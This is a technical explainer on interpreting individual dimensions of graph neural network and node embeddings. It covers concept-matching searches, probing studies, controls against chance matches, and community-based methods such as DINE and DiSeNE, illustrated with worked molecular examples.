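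They also used an artificial network with five-node "houses" attached to a random graph. For nodes in the houses, degree and the number of triangles were among the most influential features. But a message-passing network cannot count triangles from connections alone, so for the GNNs the triangle count is probably a proxy for something else that distinguishes the houses, such as the degrees of nearby nodes. A regression on named features can show that a feature correlates with similarity without showing that the network computes it.

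The objection is strongest for embeddings that can be rotated freely, because an unweighted cosine does not depend on the choice of axes. Two of the three embedding models in the TAGE experiments, a graph auto-encoder for the e-commerce data and GRACE for the proteins, can be rotated freely or nearly so. The variance weights in TACENR restore some dependence on the axes, because a rotation changes the variance of each dimension.

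The objection is weaker for a network whose axes have a special role. An explanation of one dimension leaves out the rest of the embedding, but that is fine if someone wants to understand that dimension. A chemist who finds that a toxicity model relies on dimension 50 needs to know what dimension 50 responds to, and an explanation of why two embeddings are similar would not show that.

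## Matching a dimension to named substructures

Removing bonds shows which atoms produced a dimension's value in one molecule. To describe what the dimension responds to across molecules, a researcher can list candidate properties, mark the atoms that have each one, and find the property whose atoms best match those where the dimension responds. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this for image and language networks, and Xuanyuan and colleagues adapted their method to GNNs.

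### The score

The search starts from base concepts, which are yes-or-no properties that a program can check at every node. For MUTAG, Xuanyuan and colleagues used about 27 of them, such as "is nitrogen", "is next to two oxygens", "has degree 3" and "has a neighbour of degree 1". For social networks, whose nodes have no types, they used only the degrees of a node and its neighbours.

A threshold then turns the dimension's values into a set $R$ of responding nodes. With $C$ as the set of nodes that have the concept and $x_v$ as the dimension's value at node $v$, the score is

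$$\mathrm{score}(C) = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C \cup R|} \times \frac{\sum_{v \in C \cap R} x_v}{\sum_v x_v}$$

The first factor is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 only if the two sets are identical. The second is the share of the dimension's total activation that falls inside the concept. The paper puts a minus sign in front of the score and then maximises it, which would select the worst concept, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

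Nitrobenzene, benzoic acid, methyl nitrate and dimethyl carbonate have 29 atoms between them. Dimension A responds at three: the nitrogen of nitrobenzene (A = 1), the nitrogen of methyl nitrate (A = 2) and the central carbon of dimethyl carbonate (A = 1). Pooling all 29 atoms gives these scores:

| Description | Atoms it fits | IoU | Share of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is nitrogen | 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
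| Has at least three oxygen neighbours | 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| Has at least two oxygen neighbours | 4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Is nitrogen AND NOT at least three oxygen neighbours | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.08 |
| Is nitrogen OR at least three oxygen neighbours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The fourth description picks out the nitro group and scores only 0.08. On nitrobenzene and benzoic acid alone it would score 1.

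The second factor matters when the threshold is high. With a threshold of 1.5, only the nitrogen of methyl nitrate responds, so a description of nitrate esters has a perfect IoU. The description's score is only 0.5, because half of A's activation is on other atoms.

Xuanyuan and colleagues compute the score for each graph separately and average the results, but the score can be undefined for some graphs. Benzoic acid has no nitrogen and A is 0 at all its atoms, so both factors for "is nitrogen" are 0/0. The average over the four molecules is 0.5 if the program counts benzoic acid's score as 0, 0.75 if it counts it as 1, and 0.67 if it skips the molecule. The published formula doesn't include a rule for this case. If undefined scores count as 0, even a perfect description of A would score only 0.75, and a dimension that rarely responds would look hard to interpret.

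### The search over AND, OR and NOT

Single concepts seldom fit well, so the search combines them into formulas. It keeps a short list of the best formulas so far, known as a beam. In each round, it uses AND or OR to join every formula in the beam to each base concept or its negation. It then scores the results and keeps the top ten.

For A, "at least two oxygen neighbours" has the highest score after the first round, 0.75, and the second round finds the OR formula that scores 1. A beam that kept only one formula would have missed the OR formula, because adding to "at least two oxygen neighbours" doesn't improve its score when the vocabulary is elements and oxygen counts. No concept in that vocabulary excludes the carboxyl carbon of benzoic acid without also excluding an atom where A responds.

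A beam of ten can fail in the same way. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) compared beam search on image networks with a search that provably finds the best formula. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the beam's explanations were not the best available. Concepts in GNN vocabularies overlap heavily, since every atom with three oxygen neighbours also has at least two. With a small vocabulary, though, every formula can be tried on a dataset the size of MUTAG, because 27 base concepts give only about 160,000 formulas of up to three concepts by their counting method.

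### What a winning OR can mean

The search keeps an OR when the second part covers responding nodes that the first part misses. A formula such as "is nitrogen OR has at least three oxygen neighbours" looks like a description of a polysemantic dimension, and sometimes it is. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 dimensions of an image network along with their formulas and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

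But an OR can also mean that the vocabulary lacks a word for what the dimension responds to. One of their formulas was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images showed that the dimension responded to vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Of the 88 dimensions they judged meaningful, 28 had formulas whose terms had no obvious connection in words.

A is a similar case to the vertical rails. It counts an atom's oxygen neighbours and adds one if the atom is a nitrogen, which is a single rule that the vocabulary can express only in pieces. When the best match is an OR, it is therefore worth looking for a property that its parts share, adding that property to the vocabulary and running the search again. If the new concept alone matches as well as the OR did, the dimension probably follows a single rule.

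### What the search found in trained networks

In 2022, Xuanyuan and colleagues trained one network on each of four benchmarks. Each network had 64 dimensions per layer, sum pooling, and a single linear layer from the pooled vector to two class scores. Three networks used GIN layers, and the one for Reddit-Binary used GCN layers because they trained more stably on its large graphs.

On MUTAG, some dimensions besides the nitro and ring ones counted towards "not mutagenic". Dimension 22 appeared to respond to any part of a molecule outside the carbon rings and nitro groups. The ring dimensions typically contributed much more to the prediction than the others, which makes sense for this dataset. According to CERN's *GNNExplainer on MUTAG Dataset*, compounds with three or more fused rings are much more mutagenic than those with one or two. Since MUTAG is a collection of nitro compounds, the presence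 of a nitro group can't separate its classes, although the number of nitro groups still might.

In Reddit-Binary, the nodes of a graph are the users in a thread, and the network has to classify the thread as question-and-answer or discussion. Dimension 20 responded when a user's degree was above a certain value. Dimension 51 responded to a pattern in which a few users answer many others, a strong sign of a question-and-answer thread. Dimension 46 responded to users more than one step from any high-degree user, such as those at the end of a long chain of comments.

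The task in IMDB-Binary is to classify networks of film collaborations as action or romance. Almost all the active dimensions of the graph neural network depended on degree. Dimension 21 responded to nodes with a degree of at most 7 and pushed the prediction towards action, while dimension 12 responded to nodes with a degree of at most 5 and pushed it towards romance. If the two responded equally strongly, subtracting dimension 12 from dimension 21 would leave only the nodes of degree 6 or 7, so the model may use a difference that neither description mentions. Many of the model's dimensions had a perfect score of 1.

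Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that GNN dimensions are more interpretable than those of image and language networks, and attribute this to GNNs having fewer layers. However, the scores are hard to compare because the methods set thresholds differently. Mu and Andreas, whose formulas reached an average IoU of only 0.10 on images, counted a dimension as responding at just the top 0.5% of positions, whereas the GNN search uses whichever threshold gives the best score.

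### Several dimensions for the same thing

At least three dimensions of the MUTAG network acted more or less as nitro detectors, with slightly different formulas. This overlap makes erasure misleading, a common test of importance that sets a dimension to 0 and measures how much the prediction changes.

Suppose a network has three copies of A, a dimension that responds to nitro groups, and predicts mutagenicity with probability sigmoid(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ − 1.5). All three copies equal 1 for nitrobenzene, so the probability is 0.82. Erasing any one copy, by setting it to 0, lowers the probability to 0.62, and the prediction is still "mutagenic". Someone testing one copy at a time could therefore conclude that the nitro group doesn't matter. But erasing all three lowers the probability to 0.18. For this reason, dimensions with similar formulas or strongly correlated values should be erased together.

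*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) reports the same kind of duplication, where the same subgraphs describe several parts of a GNN. It suggests that the cause may be redundancy, or that two dimensions may respond to the same carbon-nitrogen bond, one at the carbon and the other at the nitrogen. Such dimensions never respond at the same atom, but sum pooling can make them equivalent. For example, if one dimension responds with 1 at the nitrogen of every nitro group and another responds with 1 at each of the group's two oxygens, the second is always twice the first after pooling.

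### Importance, training time and depth

Because erasure worked poorly, Xuanyuan and colleagues measured a dimension's importance by how differently it affects the two class scores. With $n$ as the pooled value and $w_1$ and $w_2$ as its weights for the two classes, the variance they use simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1 n,\, w_2 n) = \frac{n^2 (w_1 - w_2)^2}{4}$$

which they average over all graphs. A dimension that raises both scores equally has no importance, and they did find dimensions in the IMDB-Binary network with positive weights for both classes.

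They then trained ten models on MUTAG and ten on Reddit-Binary and compared each dimension's importance with its interpretability, defined as the score of its best formula. They found no negative correlation between the two, but suggest that important dimensions are harder to summarise because the most important ones had interpretability scores around 0.5. However, most dimensions scored around 0.5 regardless of importance, so the most important ones would probably score about that anyway.

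Longer training made dimensions harder to match. Two MUTAG models trained for 100 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data) had the same test accuracy, but the dimensions of the model trained for 100 epochs were significantly more interpretable. On Reddit-Binary, the first 50 epochs improved accuracy and reduced interpretability only slightly. After that, interpretability dropped sharply while accuracy hardly changed.

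This could mean that networks trade interpretability for accuracy, as the paper suggests. It also means that some of the best matches come from networks that have barely learned anything. The base concepts describe a node and its neighbours, and a GNN layer computes sums over those same nodes even when its weights are random. A high score therefore isn't evidence that training produced the match.

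Network depth also complicates the matching. In ten-layer networks, average interpretability fell from layer to layer, and Xuanyuan and colleagues suspect a link to over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all node vectors alike. But their MUTAG concepts cover at most two steps from a node, while a dimension in the tenth layer can depend on atoms ten steps away. The scores may have fallen only because the concepts were too small to describe what dimensions in deeper layers respond to.

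### How a good score can mislead

The search can return only descriptions that the vocabulary can express, so it can't identify a ring detector if the vocabulary has no concept for rings. If the vocabulary does include rings, the search may still mistake another dimension for a ring detector. For example, dimension B responds to carbons with at least two carbon neighbours. In the four molecules above, these are exactly the 12 ring carbons, so "is in a ring" and "is a carbon with at least two carbon neighbours" both score 1. When propane and octane are added, B responds at seven more atoms, none of them in a ring, and the ring description's score falls to 12/19 × 13/20 = 0.41 while the correct description still scores 1. A larger dataset helps only if it contains atoms that fit one description but not the other.

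Common concepts also score well by chance. If a concept covers a fraction $q$ of nodes and has nothing to do with a dimension that responds at a fraction $p$, the expected score is approximately

$$q \times \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

The score expected by chance is about 0.001 when the dimension responds at 5% of nodes and the concept fits 5% of nodes, 0.17 when both fractions are 50%, and 0.74 when both are 90%. A score of 0.5 can therefore be excellent for one dimension and worse than chance for another. Even a perfect score needs caution, because a dimension that responds at every node perfectly matches any concept that fits every node.

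*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) addresses this in image networks by allowing only concepts that cover at most half the data. It also replaces IoU with the AUC, the chance that a random input with the concept has a higher value than a random input without it. In tests where the correct concept was known, both measures were 95–99% accurate on networks whose output had a position in the image. On ordinary image classifiers, the AUC found the right concept 73–87% of the time and the IoU method about 19%. A GNN's node values have a position in the graph, so the 95–99% result is the closer comparison.

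The AUC also has a weakness, because it can be high for a concept that misses responding atoms. For A, "is nitrogen" misses one of the three responding atoms but has an AUC of 0.98, and "is the nitrogen of methyl nitrate" misses two but has an AUC of 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures for this kind of error by removing half of a correct concept's labels, or by adding wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. IoU, the F1 score, cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. The AUC failed, as did the popular method of checking only the inputs with the highest values, which can't distinguish a correct concept from one that is too broad.

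Finally, testing 160,000 formulas against 64 dimensions makes about 10 million comparisons, and some will fit well by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model that has random weights. Several of the model's internal directions correlated, at the usual significance level of 0.05, with whether a film review was positive.

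### Controls for a match

The easiest control is to test the formula on graphs that were not used in the search. Xuanyuan and colleagues searched on the training graphs, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to find and to evaluate an explanation. For example, the winning formula for A fits any nitrogen, but every nitrogen in the four molecules has at least two oxygen neighbours. The longer formula "(is nitrogen AND has at least two oxygen neighbours) OR has at least three oxygen neighbours" therefore also scores 1 on these molecules, and most people would have chosen the shorter one. Nicotinic acid has a nitrogen in its ring with no oxygen neighbours, where A is 0. Adding this one molecule lowers the shorter formula's score to 0.75, while the longer formula still scores 1.

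Shuffling shows what scores chance can produce. If A's 29 values are assigned to the atoms at random, "is nitrogen" scores 0.5 or more only once in 203 shuffles. That is reassuring if the concept was chosen in advance, but not if it was the highest scorer in a long search. A fair comparison repeats the whole search on each shuffled version and counts how often the best score matches the real one. This accounts for every formula tried.

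Shuffling wrongly treats the atoms in a molecule as independent. The six carbons of benzene, for example, always have the same value, so they amount to one observation rather than six. The significance test that Bykov and colleagues use also assumes independence, which is more reasonable for separate images than for atoms. When used on atoms, both methods make chance matches look rarer than they are.

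An untrained network avoids this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends keeping the architecture, replacing the weights with random ones and running the same analysis. The atoms, bonds and message-passing scheme stay the same. If dimensions of the untrained network detect nitro groups equally well, training did not produce that ability. The description of the trained dimension may still be true, but it is little evidence of what the network learned.

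The paper also suggests randomly rotating the trained embedding to test whether single dimensions are the right thing to match. For example, the formula "is a carbon with at least two carbon neighbours" scores 1 on B but only 0.61 on A′, the 45-degree mixture of A and B. If a network's axes are meaningful, formulas should likewise match its original dimensions better than the rotated ones. The test requires short formulas, because a longer one that joins the descriptions of A and B with OR describes A′ perfectly.

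### Matching is not probing

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a property from the whole embedding. A property can be easy to predict this way even when no single dimension tracks it, so a successful probe does not show that any one dimension matches the property.

The 45-degree rotation of A and B is an example. Nitrobenzene and benzoic acid have the same value on A′, and nitrobenzene falls between propane and octane on B′. So no threshold on either dimension can separate the three molecules with a positive sum-pooled A from the other three. A linear probe that uses both dimensions separates them without error, because (A′ − B′)/√2 equals A.

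If one dimension separates the nodes that have a property from those that don't, a linear probe can put all its weight on that dimension and do just as well. Probing is therefore a quick first step. If a linear probe fails, searching for a single dimension that detects the property is unlikely to succeed.

### What probes have found in graph networks

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, trained two message-passing networks and four graph transformers, which let distant atoms exchange information directly, to predict an electronic property of molecules. They then trained linear probes to detect ten substructures, such as benzene rings and ketones, in the frozen embeddings, and did the same for untrained copies of the networks. The average AUCs were:

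| Network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 |

Only GCN and TokenGT gained from training. Much of the information was already in the input, which included whether each atom was part of a ring. Adding up the atoms' input features gave an average of 0.844. Without the untrained column, the trained scores would look like evidence that the networks had learned chemistry.

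They also compared molecules containing a nitro group with the same molecules after replacing the group with hydrogen. The embeddings moved in much the same direction each time, and more than half of the variation lay along a single line. Removing the group also makes the molecule smaller, so part of that direction may reflect size. The same data could show whether one dimension accounts for the change. Replacing the nitro group of nitrobenzene with hydrogen gives benzene and lowers sum-pooled A from 1 to 0 while B stays at 6, so all of the change is in A. In the rotated embedding, the change would be split equally between A′ and B′.

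Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, probed for properties of the graph's structure. One of their datasets consists of random graphs with an attached grid (four squares), an attached house (one square and a triangle), or both, and the network has to recognise the graphs with both. The probes predicted the number of squares better than any other property tested, and the researchers conclude that the networks solve the task by counting squares.

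Message passing cannot count squares in general, so a dimension that tracks the number of squares may be responding to something simpler. Suppose half the graphs have both a grid and a house, a quarter have only the grid and a quarter have only the house. The class label alone then explains 58% of the variance in the number of squares (an R² of 0.58), so any network that gets the labels right will appear to encode a good deal about squares. The number of independent rings, which is edges minus nodes plus one, explains 93%. It is 2 with a house, 4 with a grid and 6 with both, provided the random part has no cycles and each attachment uses one edge, and a network can compute it by adding up degrees.

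On ClinTox, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic drugs, Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues could predict a molecule's average degree from the pooled embedding with an R² of 0.81, and its spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records the edges) with an R² of 0.74. They connect both properties to toxicity, but the R² for the spectral radius had fallen to 0.07 by the last layer they probed. Being able to predict the spectral radius from the pooled embedding is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict toxicity.

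*Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (Stepurko and Laulainen, 2026), a study of crystals, has the most thorough controls. It probed two large networks, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, that had learned to predict the energies and forces in a material from the positions of its atoms. The study used 154,875 crystals and nine properties, five of which the networks had not been trained on. Probes with shuffled labels scored no better than chance.

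The gain over untrained copies varied widely between properties. Training raised the R² by 0.38–0.41 for a crystal's energy relative to its most stable competitors, and by 0.27–0.30 for the band gap, which separates metals from insulators. For density and stiffness it raised the R² by only 0.03–0.06, so the probes could recover most of that information from untrained copies. Running the untrained control on only one property would not have revealed this variation.

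One of their checks revealed an error that testing on held-out data could not. A probe using every feature of UMA-S identified a crystal's symmetry class with an F1 score of 0.897. When they rotated the test crystals, which does not change the crystals' symmetry, the score fell to 0.408. The probe had relied on how the database orients its crystals, and the held-out crystals came from the same database. Features that do not depend on orientation scored about the same before and after the rotation.

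Stepurko and Laulainen state that their results show which properties a probe can predict, not whether the networks use them to compute energies and forces. Their probes, like those of the two earlier studies, also read whole vectors. To test whether one dimension is enough, one can train a second probe on only the best dimension and compare the two probes on the same held-out graphs. If they score about the same, that dimension is worth describing. If the whole-vector probe does much better, the property is spread over several dimensions, and a label for any one of them would be incomplete.

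## Reading dimensions as groups of edges in one large graph

A social network or a map of protein interactions is usually one large graph, so there are no other graphs to rank by a dimension's value. But the graph has thousands of edges, and many embeddings of such graphs are trained to predict those edges. Researchers therefore describe a dimension by the edges it helps to predict. They then check whether those edges form a community, which is a group of nodes with many edges between them and few to the rest of the graph.

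Much of this research uses embeddings that do not come from GNNs. The most common source is DeepWalk, which takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that appear close together in a walk. It keeps a table with one vector per node and adjusts the entries directly, whereas a GNN computes a node's vector from its neighbours. Edge masks and gradients don't work here, because removing an edge changes a DeepWalk vector only after retraining. LINE, node2vec and SDNE aren't GNNs either. The GNNs in this section are GraphSAGE, Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), a related method called GMI, and graph auto-encoders such as Kipf and Welling's (GAE).

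### How much a dimension contributes to an edge

Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, start from the dot product that such embeddings use to predict edges. For nodes with vectors $u$ and $v$, they take the average of the products $u_d v_d$ over all $D$ dimensions and subtract the same average without dimension $d$. The result is the utility of dimension $d$ for that edge. With $\bar p$ as the average over all dimensions, the products other than $d$'s add up to $D\bar p - u_d v_d$, so the utility is

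$$\mu_d(u,v) = \bar p - \frac{D\bar p - u_d v_d}{D-1} = \frac{u_d v_d - \bar p}{D-1}$$

An edge belongs to a dimension if its utility on that dimension is positive, which happens exactly when its product there is above its average product across all dimensions. For $u = (2, 0.5)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, the products are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25. The utilities are 0.75 and −0.75, so the edge belongs to the first dimension.

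The utilities of an edge always add up to zero, so with two dimensions, every edge belongs to exactly one of them unless the products tie. One of the paper's illustrations is a two-dimensional DeepWalk embedding of friendships in a karate club. Its edges had to fall into two groups, but where they divide is informative. An edge can also belong to a dimension that lowers its dot product. For example, if the products are −1 and −3, the first dimension has a utility of 1.

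Unlike the dot product, utility depends on the axes. Rotating $u$ and $v$ by 45 degrees can change the two products to 0 and 2.5, which moves the edge to the second dimension.

Utility identifies the edges a dimension helps to predict, which may not be the edges that produced its values. In the nitrobenzene example, the product at a bond between two ring carbons is 0 on A and 1 on B, so the utilities are −0.5 and 0.5 and all six ring bonds belong to B. At the other three bonds both products are 0, so A has no bonds, although the two N–O bonds determine its value. A product is positive only if both ends of an edge respond, and A is positive at only one atom.

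### Scoring dimensions against communities

Once each dimension has a set of edges $E_d$, Piaggesi and colleagues compare it with each community's edges $P_i$. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of $E_d$ that lies in the community with the share of the community that $E_d$ covers:

$$\mathrm{F1}(E_d, P_i) = \frac{2\,|E_d \cap P_i|}{|E_d| + |P_i|}$$

If a dimension has 12 edges and 8 of them are in a community of 10 edges, F1 is 16/22 = 0.73. The dimension's community score is its highest F1 over all communities.

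The communities come from the Louvain method, a standard algorithm that searches for densely connected groups. Piaggesi and colleagues ran it on the same graph, so the score measures agreement between two analyses of the same edges. It doesn't test agreement with outside facts, such as the subjects of papers in a citation network. Large communities also raise the score that an unselective dimension can get. For example, a dimension that contains every edge scores 0.40 if the largest community has a quarter of the edges.

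A second score measures how concentrated a dimension is. The paper defines it as the entropy of an even distribution over $E_d$, divided by its largest possible value, which reduces to

$$\frac{\log |E_d|}{\log |E|}$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges. Lower is better, and the logarithm makes large differences look small. On Wiki, a network of 11,592 links between web pages, DeepWalk scored 0.820 and its DINE version 0.688. These correspond to typical dimensions of about 2,150 and 625 edges.

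Both published scores are averages over the best dimensions only. Piaggesi and colleagues rank the dimensions by score and keep the top ones until they cover 90% of the edges. A good average is therefore weak evidence about a dimension chosen for another reason, for example because a downstream model relies on it.

### Rewriting an embedding so that its dimensions match communities

Ordinary embeddings scored poorly, so Piaggesi and colleagues built an autoencoder, a network that rewrites its input in a new form and then reconstructs the input from it. For a node with original embedding $x$, it computes

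$$h = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_0 x + b_0), \qquad \tilde{x} = W_1 h + b_1$$

The new embedding $h$ has $K$ dimensions with values between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction. The training loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \tilde{x}) + L_{\mathrm{orth}} + L_{\mathrm{size}}$$

Both extra terms use $m_d(u,v) = h_d(u)\,h_d(v)/K$ in place of the utility. The paper argues that $m_d$ and the utility are nearly equal when $K$ is large, but this also requires most dimensions to be close to zero for any given edge. If every $h_d$ value were 0.5, every utility would be 0, while every $m_d$ would be $0.25/K$.

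For the orthogonality term, the program adds up $m_d(u,v)$ over all nodes $u$, which gives each node $v$ one number per dimension. With these numbers in a matrix $P$ and $I$ as the identity matrix, the term is

$$L_{\mathrm{orth}} = \mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{PP^\top}{\|PP^\top\|_F},\ \frac{I}{\|I\|_F}\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Nothing in $P$ is negative, so this can reach zero only if no node is positive on two dimensions. In effect, the term assigns each node to one group.

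The size term prevents all nodes from ending up in the same group. With $s_d$ as the total of $m_d$ over all pairs of nodes and $q_d$ as dimension $d$'s share of the combined total, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{size}} = \log K + \sum_d q_d \log q_d$$

This is zero only when all dimensions have equal totals, so it favours groups of equal size even where the real communities differ.

This loss doesn't use the graph's edges, because its sums run over all pairs of nodes, connected or not. DINE's only input is the original embedding, so any community it finds was already recoverable from that embedding.

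For example, suppose a graph has four nodes. Nodes a and b share an edge and both have the embedding (1, 1), while c and d share an edge and both have the embedding (1, −1). The product across each edge is 1 in both dimensions, so every utility is 0 and neither dimension has any edges. The autoencoder can turn the vectors into approximately (1, 0) for a and b and (0, 1) for c and d. Each new dimension then matches one pair, and the original values can still be recovered as $x_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $x_2 = h_1 - h_2$.

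DINE changed the community and link prediction scores on real networks as follows. The link prediction score is the chance that the embedding ranks a hidden edge above a random pair of unconnected nodes.

| Network | DeepWalk, community score | DeepWalk, link score | GAE, community score | GAE, link score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.433 → 0.641 | 0.945 → 0.947 | 0.420 → 0.526 | 0.952 → 0.920 |
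| PubMed | 0.422 → 0.605 | 0.964 → 0.933 | 0.487 → 0.593 | 0.958 → 0.961 |
| Blog | 0.432 → 0.590 | 0.756 → 0.747 | 0.496 → 0.600 | 0.869 → 0.820 |
| Flickr | 0.499 → 0.657 | 0.656 → 0.759 | 0.625 → 0.595 | 0.894 → 0.911 |
| Wiki | 0.445 → 0.652 | 0.848 → 0.905 | 0.460 → 0.631 | 0.942 → 0.942 |

The community scores rose in every case but one, the GNN on Flickr, though they rose less for the GNN than for DeepWalk. Link prediction scores fell by at most 0.05. Each number is the best over several embedding sizes, and DINE could start from embeddings of up to 512 dimensions, while the plain embeddings had at most 128. The "before" and "after" scores in the same row may therefore come from different embeddings.

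### Whether the rewritten embedding explains the original

DINE's community labels describe the new dimensions, so anyone asking what original dimension 50 responds to has to use the second half of the autoencoder, which expresses each original dimension as a weighted sum of the new ones. In the four-node example, $x_2 = h_1 - h_2$ means that the second original dimension is positive in one group and negative in the other. This works if the reconstruction of that dimension is accurate and only a few weights are large. If 40 communities contribute about equally, the original dimension still has no short description.

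A linear downstream model is easier to translate. If its weights on the original embedding are $w$, then $w^\top x \approx (W_1^\top w)^\top h$ plus a constant, so its prediction is approximately a weighted sum of communities.

The same translation does not work for link prediction, because the rewritten embedding's dot products can rank pairs differently from the original's. DeepWalk's link score on Flickr rose by 0.10 after the rewriting, so the ranking changed a good deal in at least that case, and explaining the rewritten embedding's link predictions would not explain the original's.

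Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues (2026), in *Population-scale network embeddings expose educational divides in network structure*, applied DINE to a network of all 17.4 million residents of the Netherlands. Its 1.4 billion ties connect neighbours, colleagues, relatives, classmates and members of the same household. They made the embeddings with DeepWalk and LINE, not a GNN, and used them to predict which participants in a national survey had voted for a right-wing populist party in 2023. In the original 32-dimensional DeepWalk embedding, all dimensions mattered about equally. After DINE, dimension 17 mattered much more than the others, although the predictions were no more accurate. This is what one would expect if the original axes were arbitrary and DINE had chosen more useful ones.

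In the preprint of the same study, Lüken and colleagues (2025) computed the utility of dimension 17 for every tie to find out what the dimension responds to. The utilities were mostly positive between university classmates and somewhat negative between vocational classmates. People with high values on the dimension were less likely to vote populist. A second embedding gave similar results for education. The label "education" came from the types of ties and from registry data, and did not require matching the dimension to a community.

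They interpret a negative utility as a tie between two similar people who both have low values on dimension 17. But the product of two people's values is 0 whether both have 0 or one has 1 and the other 0. If the other products are equal, the utility is the same too. Negative utilities between vocational classmates could therefore also come from ties between dissimilar people. Comparing the two people's values directly would show which is the case.

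### Training for communities from the start

A year after DINE, three of its four authors proposed DiSeNE, which trains the embedding and its community structure together. Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024), in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, also changed the way they assign edges to dimensions. They compare an edge's product on dimension $d$ with the average product on that same dimension over all edges:

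$$\phi_d(u,v) = h_d(u)\,h_d(v) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u',v') \in E} h_d(u')\,h_d(v')$$

Multiplying all of a dimension's values by 10 no longer changes which edges belong to it, but under DINE's definition it could give that dimension most of the graph's edges. For nitrobenzene, the ring bonds have $\phi_B = 1 - 6/9 = 1/3$ and the other three have −2/3. Dimension A still has no bonds because its products are all 0.

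DiSeNE's loss has one term that gives nodes from the same random walk similar embeddings, one that discourages dimensions from covering the same edges, and one that prevents empty dimensions. The encoder can be a GNN. These are the results for three GNN-based embeddings with 128 dimensions, with the community score first and the link score (here the area under the precision-recall curve) second:

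| Network | Graph auto-encoder | With DINE | DiSeNE with a GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.299 / 0.911 | 0.569 / 0.926 | 0.834 / 0.885 |
| Wiki | 0.248 / 0.950 | 0.591 / 0.957 | 0.762 / 0.947 |
| Facebook | 0.481 / 0.994 | 0.843 / 0.992 | 0.967 / 0.993 |
| Protein interactions | 0.263 / 0.916 | 0.484 / 0.919 | 0.515 / 0.913 |

These community scores average over all 128 dimensions and weight edges by $\phi_d$, so they are not comparable with those in the DINE paper. GraphSAGE scored between 0.306 and 0.583, which suggests that ordinary GNN training does not produce dimensions that match communities well. DiSeNE matches communities far better on three of the four networks and is only slightly worse at link prediction, except on Cora, where the drop is larger.

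Each node's input to these GNNs was a one-hot code of its identity. This lets a GNN distinguish nodes that it could not tell apart by structure alone, and so recognise a particular community. But the network has no input for a node that was absent during training, so its dimensions explain only this graph.

More recent models build communities into the embedding. Each dimension in *TGSBM* (2026) measures how strongly a node belongs to one of several overlapping communities. In one demonstration with ten dimensions, the model still reproduced the graph closely after all but the first two were set to zero. *Archetypal Graph Generative Models* (2026) describes each node as a mixture of typical profiles, with constraints intended to leave only one valid set of axes. Its training still depends on the starting point, and the paper reports stable results from fixed starting points. Agreement between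 different random starts would be stronger evidence of stability.

Ordinary embeddings may not show such agreement, because repeated runs on the same graph with the same settings can give different embeddings. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained more than 150,000 embeddings with between 4 and 4,096 dimensions, using five methods that included the GNNs DGI and GraphSAGE. More dimensions generally made node2vec more stable, but GraphSAGE's stability often fell or fluctuated. It is therefore worth comparing two training runs here too, matching dimensions by their lists of edges.

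### Dimensions that are not communities

A dimension can have a simple meaning and still match no community. Suppose four communities each have one hub, the four hubs are all connected to each other, and no other edges run between the communities. A dimension that is 1 at the hubs and 0 elsewhere has six edges in $E_d$ if the other dimensions are 0 at the hubs. Each edge connects a different pair of communities, and DINE gives each such pair its own label. The best F1 is therefore 2/(6 + 1) = 0.29, although "is a hub" describes the dimension perfectly. Training for communities would probably break this dimension up. This is a serious gap for GNNs, because almost all the active dimensions that Xuanyuan and colleagues found in their film collaboration network depended on degree.

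Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024), in *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, describe dimensions by features of this kind instead. They use seven, including a node's degree, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that know each other), the average degree of its neighbours and its distance from the farthest node. For a node with embedding $y$ and features $f$, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they compute the Explain matrix

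$$E = \frac{y f^\top}{\|y\|\,\|f\|}$$

which has a row for each dimension and a column for each feature. They interpret a large entry as a sign that the feature defines the dimension, and draw the matrix as a heat map.

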